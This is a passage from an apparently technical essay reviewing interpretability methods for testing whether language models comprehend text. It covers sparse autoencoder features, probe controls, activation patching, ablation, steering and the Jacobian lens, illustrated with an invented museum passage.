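Features that passed the injection test went on to a second test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's most activating tokens, along with examples of reasoning that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives were texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and they counted if they activated the feature above half its maximum on the reasoning examples. False negatives were paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, and they counted if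 the feature's value stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended when Gemini had produced three of each, or after ten rounds.

Ma and colleagues applied this to 248 features in the main configurations, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature was active on a plan for explaining how attention works in image captioning and on directions for tourists who "first need to" cross a jungle to reach a ruined temple. Gemini classified it as detecting sentences that state a purpose and then list the necessary steps. Another feature, which was active on advice about ironing shirts, seemed to detect descriptions of handling things one at a time.

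This is good evidence against the simple label "reasoning feature", but the finding of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it seems. The same model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and judged the results. Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the style. In one original, the writer works out that Jane has seven stickers, gives four away and so needs a subtraction. The paraphrase states at the start that the problem requires basic arithmetic, then describes the subtraction. It contains the same facts, but arguably reports the reasoning instead of carrying it out. Since no feature passed, the results also don't show whether the procedure would detect a genuine reasoning feature.

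The paraphrases would be easier to check in a reading experiment. A person can verify that a new version of the museum passage still has Ines arriving at six, but deciding whether a text still contains the same reasoning is harder. The false positives would be passages that share the originals' wording but give a different hour or none.

### Why sparsity can favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theorem that suggests why a sparse autoencoder might select cues even when a model represents something richer. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

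h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning texts, such as "wait". The vector g is the part that varies from text to text, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder already has all k directions in its dictionary, as the columns of W, and only has to choose the values z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Because the directions are at right angles, the solution treats each one separately. It moves every component towards zero by λ/2, and sets a component to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue is a single component of size a, so it loses only λ/2. The rest of the activation consists of k − 1 components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). When k is large, almost all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem limits the expected sum of their squared values after this step:

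E‖z₂…ₖ‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In an invented example, a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps 80% of its size. With 100 other directions, u is 2, and at most 5.4% of the varying part's squared size remains. With 400 other directions, u is 4, and less than 0.01% remains.

The result depends on the assumption that the reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". Under the same assumption, a difference in means would also find only the cue, because g averages to zero over many texts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are worse than averaging. Ma and colleagues fairly describe it as motivation for their experiments.

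They also acknowledge that their tests apply to single features. A model could represent reasoning, or the situation in a passage, as a pattern across many features, each of which seems to respond to wording. The pattern as a whole could pass every test that the individual features fail.

Combining an autoencoder's features may not recover the relevant information. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained a small network to predict properties of a reasoning step, such as whether the step was correct, from the features of a conventional token-level autoencoder. For most properties, the network did about as well as simple statistical baselines, even when a second network first combined the features from every token in the step. If the autoencoder has discarded the relevant information, the experimenter has to train a probe on the original activations.

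### Random labels

Controls on the text show what a probe responds to. A probe also needs controls of its own, because it can learn a task that the model has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with random labels. Their main task was to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, and the word kept this label in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

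selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of labels to words. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to access there.

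Later work disputes what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike the real one, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random label. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity can partly reflect how clearly the model encodes each word.

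In a reading experiment, the label belongs to a whole passage, so random labels have to be assigned differently. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has one suitable control for its probes, which predict success from activations at successive positions in a model's reasoning. A probe could do well by detecting only the position and predicting the success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A reading experiment could shuffle the answerable and unanswerable labels among passages of the same length or from the same dataset.

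Shuffled labels can also reveal that the nominal chance level is wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, with a chance level of 0.28. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.33 and 0.42, for reasons that Kirin could not find. One real probe scored 0.40, which was 0.12 above nominal chance but only 0.06 above its own control. Each control was a single shuffle, so its score is also uncertain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows how to allow for this uncertainty with difference-in-means directions. It compares the real direction with directions from randomised labels and with random directions, and divides each difference by the spread of that control's scores. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages.

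Another option is to avoid training a probe. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, compares the activation a description produces in a model with the activations for the name of the thing described and for matched control names. The similarity measure corrects for vectors that are close to almost everything. In the museum example, the experimenter would check whether version A's activation is closer to the one for "six o'clock" than to those for "five o'clock" or "seven o'clock".

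None of these methods detects copying. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the word "six" as well as with Ines's arrival, so a probe that detects only the word will easily beat a shuffled control.

### A classifier that sees only the text

Training a second classifier on the passages instead of the activations tests for surface cues more directly. The comparison with the probe is fair only if both draw on the same text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later events in stories, cuts the text at the character where the model's activation was read. It represents that text with 3,072 numbers so that a smaller input doesn't put the text classifier at a disadvantage.

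Kirin tested text readers of different strengths on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model worked through synthetic logic questions, and the readers had to predict from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning whether its eventual answer would be correct. Kirin excluded responses in which an automatic check found an answer within those tokens.

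| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own tokens | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.552 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.641 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.770 |

When the only baselines are confidence and word counts, the probe seems to find information that isn't in the text. But DeBERTa, a language model built for classification, did just as well without the activations. DeBERTa's result depended on how the responses were labelled, though. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

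The probe might also have been detecting how difficult each question was. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe reached 0.683, while simple facts about each question combined with the model's confidence reached 0.681. Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which the experiments on hints had not done. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty, but the word-count classifier did so in 75%. The wrong answer came sooner in most pairs, and the probe's advantage was concentrated in those pairs, so both methods may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too early. The same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a related model.

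If a probe on a model's activations only ties with a classifier that reads the text directly, the interpretation depends on the classifier. Word counts can't represent who arrived when, so a tie with a word-count classifier suggests that surface cues explain the probe's accuracy. A fine-tuned language model may understand the passage, so a tie with it shows only that the information was available in the text. This is always true in a reading experiment, because the probed model computes its activations from the text.

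Probes sometimes clearly outperform classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify what capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the property under test in 79.1% of cases, compared with about 62% for the other classifiers. The misleading wording makes this a better test than ordinary held-out requests, where a cue learned in training would still work.

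The baselines should also include the model's uncertainty, including when the probe is a direction for answerability. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-count classifier, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty. With 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the second difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141.

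### An untrained model

A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. A probe might separate version B from version D in such a model, because a trace of the word "six" can pass through random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore argues that guessing is the wrong baseline for a probe. A probe that beats guessing may be detecting structure already in the input rather than structure that the model computes.

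The alternative is to train the same probe on many copies of the model that have random layer weights but the same token embeddings. In its early layers, the trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, represented spatial location only slightly better than 100 such copies. By the final layers, it was about 25 standard deviations ahead.

Sparse autoencoders also need this baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. A convincing explanation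 is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did separate the two with a different measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The copying feature for "six" would resemble the features in random models, whereas a feature for Ines's arrival should respond to several wordings.

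Other methods distinguish trained from random models more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual numbers of an activation, and its method scores 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models but 0.60 to 0.68 on random ones. Even a large advantage over an untrained model shows only that training matters. Induction heads, which copy earlier text, also result from training, so this baseline can't separate copying from comprehension.

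Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and fixed or restricted parts of the autoencoder at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When single features had to identify known concepts, the baselines scored 0.69 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

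In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. If this carries over to real models, an autoencoder will probably have a feature for the word "six" but may have none for something as rare as an arrival at six. If an autoencoder has no comprehension feature, that would then be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

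### Datasets the probe has not seen

A candidate should also work on passages from another source. The top features in Ma and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on the dataset. The mathematical texts and the general questions shared 32 of their top 100 features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, and only 11 at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A general reasoning feature should have ranked highly on both datasets. The overlap is weaker evidence about distributed representations, since two different lists of features can describe similar directions in activation space.

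As the experiments on answerability show, successful transfer doesn't rule out a cue that both datasets share. If every passage that supplies an answer contains the answer's words, a probe that detects those words will work on stories about museums, trains and football matches. The new dataset has to break that connection, for example by training the probe on versions B and D, then testing it on ranking versions A and E. With the invented values from the start, the copying feature gives E 0.9 and A 0.1, so a probe that relies on it will rank E, which lacks the answer, above A every time. A probe that relies on the arrival feature will rank every pair correctly, because that feature gives A 0.8 and E 0.1.

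## Testing whether the model uses what the comparison finds

A direction that ranks version A of the museum passage above version E every time carries some information about when Ines arrived, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Activations contain much information that doesn't affect the output. For example, probes recovered the hinted option even from models that rejected the hint. Controls on the text can't detect this, because information about the arrival changes with the passage whether or not the model uses it. The experimenter has to change the activations themselves and see whether the answer changes.

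### Three interventions on the museum passage

Suppose subtracting the model's activations on version D from those on version A gives a candidate direction v at one layer and one token position. In both versions the museum closes at five. Ines arrives an hour later in A and "some time" later in D. When asked what hour she arrives, the model answers "six" for A and says the hour is unknown for D.

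Patching carries an activation from one run into the other:

1. Run the model on version A and save the activation at the chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on version D and put the saved activation in place of D's own.
3. Let the remaining layers run and measure how far the output has moved towards "six".

One way to measure the movement is to take m, the log-probability of "six" minus the log-probability of the reply that the hour is unknown, and compute

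effect = (m_patched − m_D) / (m_A − m_D)

If m is 4 for A, −2 for D and 1 after the patch, the effect is 0.5. The experimenter can patch the whole activation or only its component along v. Patching from D into A instead tests whether the answer depends on what the patch removes.

Ablation removes the candidate from the run on version A. With v̂ standing for v scaled to length one, the change is

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

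A less disruptive version of this test sets the component to its average over many passages instead of to zero. If the model relies on the component, it should stop answering "six". If it still answers "six", the result is ambiguous, because the model could have recomputed the hour at a later token by attending to "five" and "an hour". Other components could also have taken over, as some retrieval heads did when experimenters masked the active ones.

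Steering adds the candidate to the run on version D:

h ← h + αv

Because v is the average difference in activation between the two kinds of passage, setting α = 1 moves D's activation by about the usual distance between the activations for versions A and D.

A question about the hour can't distinguish a record of Ines's arrival from a mere push towards the word "six", since both lead to the same answer. Other questions can, as these predictions show:

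| Test | Record of the arrival, in use | Record of the arrival, not in use | Push towards the word "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from A into D, ask for the hour | "six" | no change | "six" |
| Ablate in A, ask for the hour | no longer "six" | no change | "six" less likely |
| Steer D, ask how many hours before eight she arrived | "two" | no change | "six" or no change |
| Steer D, ask how many friends she brought | no change | no change | "six" |

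The question about eight o'clock is the most useful one, because it applies the criterion that comprehension should support inferences the text doesn't state.

### How an intervention can mislead

A late-layer activation from the last token of version A's prompt may represent little more than the next word. Patching it into version D will produce "six", but patching it into a question about the days of the week might do the same. The experiment then shows only that the activation carries the answer, not how the model reached it. Patching at the passage tokens, before the question, reduces this risk, as does asking a question whose answer differs from the patched content.

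An intervention can also push an activation outside the range that any text would produce. *Contrastive* vectors are prone to this when α is large, and repeated changes can be as harmful as large ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* rotated an activation towards a target without changing its length. Doing this once, just before the answer, gave accuracies of 80% and 82% in two models, but doing it at every generated token gave 6% in both. A wrong answer after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the removed direction, unless removing a random direction of similar size does much less damage.

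A third problem is harder to notice. Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for version A and 0 for version D, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, although later layers would make "six" more likely if it rose. Patching from A into D then has these effects:

| What the experimenter patches | D's activation afterwards | Effect on "six" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | none |
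| The first entry | (1, 0) | none |
| The second entry | (0, 0) | none |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | more likely |

The diagonal direction combines an entry that the model ignores with a pathway that is dormant on both passages, yet it seems to pass both kinds of test because it separates A from D and changes the answer. Makelov and co-authors warned of this illusion in 2023. In the example, the difference vector A − D is (1, 0) and has no effect, so the danger is greatest when a search procedure picks a direction for its effect on the output. It is a warning sign if patching along one direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation does.

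### Intermediate answers, stated and unstated

Two-step questions make it easier to separate a representation the model uses from the answer, because the result of the first step isn't the answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, testing the open models LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B. They paired a question about the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia with one that gives the intermediate answer, association football, in place of the description.

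The logit lens showed the same order in both kinds of question. In LLaMA-2-7B, the intermediate answer's score peaked before the final answer's. The model's mistakes were often consistent with this order. For example, it answered "Italy" to the question about Chinaglia, apparently linking "home country" to the man instead of the sport.

Li and colleagues then changed activations so that the intermediate answer's words had the lowest score in the vocabulary, and report that this affected the final answer. They also patched outputs from the question that states the intermediate answer into the one that doesn't, and found that attention outputs around layers 18 and 19 made the correct final answer more likely. This patch has the weakness just described, since both questions have the same final answer and the output could have carried "England". That is less likely because the layers largely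 matched those where suppressing the intermediate answer had an effect. A patch from a question about another sport would settle it, because the answer should then change to that sport's home country.

Written reasoning states many intermediate results, and an experimenter can test whether the activations behind them help a model that has to answer immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested this with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including school mathematics, logic puzzles, dates, navigation and film recommendations. Each model first reasoned in writing. The experimenters then patched the activation from each token of the reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt for the answer alone. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

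| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering at once | 46% | 52% |
| Accuracy after written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Patched activations that give the correct answer | 17% | 28% |
| Average AUROC of probes for this label | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Most patches failed, and the share of correct answers fell well below what the models achieved without any patch. This may be partly because an activation from the middle of a sentence can lead the model to continue that sentence, and the experimenters counted a reply with no readable answer as wrong. On Qwen's six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of patches succeeded, which is about what guessing would give. Multistep arithmetic is more informative. LLaMA answered only 0.4% of these problems correctly without reasoning, but 11% of the activations from its reasoning led to the correct number.

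The probes predicted from a single activation whether patching it would work, more accurately than the position controls described earlier, and they usually beat chance on tasks they hadn't seen. For LLaMA, the average AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.71 when the reasoning type was the same and 0.65 when it was different. Some of this accuracy could reflect the kind of token. An activation just after an equals sign is more likely to produce a number than one in the middle of an explanation, even when both occupy the same position in their texts.

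The experimenters next built a separate direction for each question:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the question's recovering activations and c⁻ is the average of its failed ones. Turning the last activation of the direct prompt towards d raised accuracy to 85% in LLaMA and 86% in Qwen, higher than with written reasoning. Turning it towards c⁻ lowered accuracy to 9% in LLaMA and 16% in Qwen.

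These gains don't show that the models had solved the problems internally, because the experimenters needed the correct answers to build the directions. Each question supplied about 200 activations on average, and with four options, some patches would produce the right letter by luck. Averaging those could yield a vector for that letter. An activation recorded just before the model wrote the result could also carry the result.

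One finding goes against this explanation. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA wrote out short calculations after the intervention rather than just stating a number, using 39 tokens on average instead of 179. The direction must sometimes start a computation. Averaging the directions over all the questions of a task removed the benefit entirely, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. This result fits both accounts, because averaging would cancel either an answer or a partial solution that is specific to one question.

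### Removing narrative features

Ablation can also test whether a whole group of features matters for understanding stories. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rated texts from 1 to 5 for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the world, and averaged the three ratings. They selected SAE features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with this average. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, under 1% of each model's total.

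They disabled these features and compared the effect on accuracy with that of disabling the same number of random features. In XStoryCloze, the model must choose the coherent ending to a four-sentence story. CosmosQA contains questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. OpenBookQA, the control, contains elementary science questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the change from disabling random features.

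| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| XStoryCloze, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| XStoryCloze, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The features therefore help the models on the story tests but not noticeably on the science questions. They also affect what the models write. When Liu and colleagues disabled the features most closely tied to characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it instead wrote instructions beginning "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

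The features could produce all of these results without representing a story's content. In both models, some of the features most strongly correlated with narrative have automatic labels about punctuation and the ends of sentences. Random features are also a lenient comparison, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text, whereas the experimenters chose the narrative ones for being active on stories. A stricter control would disable features that are equally active on stories but unrelated to the narrative score. Liu and colleagues call it circular to test sense-making with narrative tasks and then conclude that narrative representations are a resource for sense-making. The smaller losses on CosmosQA, which depends more on unstated causes, are another reason not to treat the features as a mechanism for inference.

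Patching between two stories can test a more specific mechanism. In 2025, Prakash and co-authors used pairs of stories that differ in one fact to examine how a model tracks what each character believes. On their account, the model keeps markers that link a character, an object and the object's state. When asked a question, it uses these markers to look up the right state, then retrieves the word for that state.

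On this account, reading has the same two steps as copying. The model selects a fact and then copies the word for it to the output. In version B of the museum passage, swapping the markers attached to "five" and "six" should make the model answer "five", even though both words stay where they are. That result would support the claim that the model keeps a record of who arrived when. The account is less helpful for version A, where the hour isn't in the passage, so the model has no word to copy.

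### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it were already in the form the last layer uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the layers in between. Their Jacobian lens starts from the effect that a small change in an activation would have on the final layer, at the same position and every later one. A Jacobian is the matrix of such effects. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

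J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)], for t′ ≥ t

The letter ℓ stands for the layer, t for the position of the change and t′ for the position of its effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's own rescaling. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. The output is a ranked list of the words that the activation inclines the model to produce, now or later. Because the average covers many contexts, a word can rank highly even when the model isn't about to produce it.

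Each token in the vocabulary also gets a direction of its own at each layer, which the experimenters can use to intervene. To exchange a source concept s for a target concept u, they place the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amount of each concept in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

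### Swapping a concept the model never states

Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the output. When they swapped it for "ant" in those layers, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random concept of the same kind made the corresponding answer the model's top answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

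The direction for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would simply have inserted the new answer. To check, the experimenters also swapped the final answers directly and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model. If that swap had only inserted an answer, it should have worked at the same depth as the direct swap, so the result is reasonable evidence against the most obvious confound.

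Another test used the lens to examine contrastive directions. For 90 questions, the experimenters built a difference-in-means direction for each intermediate concept from prompts that implied it with different clues. They split each direction into a small part that a few lens directions could reproduce, usually 10% to 15% of its variance, and a large remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they also stopped it from altering the lens content in later layers. Most of a difference vector can therefore have little to do with the answer, even when the vector identifies the right concept.

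Lens directions are derived from effects on the output, so a swap could in principle activate a dormant pathway. Ablation helps because it removes concepts without installing new ones. The experimenters removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero.

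The method worked less well for some kinds of concept. One experiment swapped a country, month, animal or number word in 16 sentence types, such as those asking for a country's capital or language. The right answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best. Number words worked poorly, apparently because they were only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its representations of them may not line up with the lens directions. So a failed attempt to swap "six" for "seven" in the museum passage would not show that the model lacks a record of the hour.

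### The same information under different questions

A model may use a representation for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named its language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

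The concept was therefore present in all four tasks, but the model relied on this representation of it in only two. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still use unaltered activations from the Spanish passage. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the language's name at the question's tokens, but changing the name throughout the passage might still have affected the continuation.

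An experiment on line length avoids this limitation because it applied the swap at every position. When the model had to continue a text with regular line breaks, it broke the line at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked what letter the count begins with, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

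A question can change what the lens finds in an unchanged passage, but only if the question comes first. With one text, "adjective" appeared at three positions when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech and at none when it only had to predict the next word, although it predicted an adjective both times. An experimenter who looks for Ines's arrival in the lens output at the passage tokens may therefore find it only when the question precedes the passage.

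Ablation also harmed extraction less than tasks that need more inference. With the widest range of layers ablated, Sonnet 4.5's scores barely changed on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, or on judging sentiment. Its scores on analogies, summaries and translation fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Scores on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

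This is consistent with the small extraction circuits other researchers have found. But extraction also involves choosing between candidates, such as the two hours in version B. If a model can do this with most of its lens content removed, the lens misses some of the comprehension the task requires.

### Reportable words and understood facts

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens content to the contents of a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel but have reservations. They wrote their commentary in discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran new experiments in response, so it isn't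 an independent replication.

One reservation is that what a model can report may differ from what it does. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it added them. They suspect the lens content has the same limitation, though they consider the evidence insufficient. In a reading experiment, a model could represent a reportable reason for its answer that played no part in producing the answer, and only an intervention would show this.

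They also question the estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at once, because many of the words are redundant. Later analyses suggest there are only about six coherent ideas. Several related words in the lens may therefore reflect one fact the model has understood, or only a topic.

However, an experiment that grew out of the exchange suggests that the model uses lens content to connect distant parts of a text. The model read sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of distractors between them. Preliminary results indicate that ablating the lens content impaired prediction across the longer gaps but not between adjacent words. The model would have to make a similar connection in a story that gives the museum's closing time several sentences before Ines arrives.

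The most serious limitation for comprehension, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lens lists single words without the relations between them. It can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Even a clear list containing "Ines", "six" and "arrived" would fit both a passage in which Ines arrived at six and one in which she left at six after someone else had arrived. Swapping "six" for "seven" might change the answer in both cases, which would show that the model uses the hour, but not which event it assigns the hour to.
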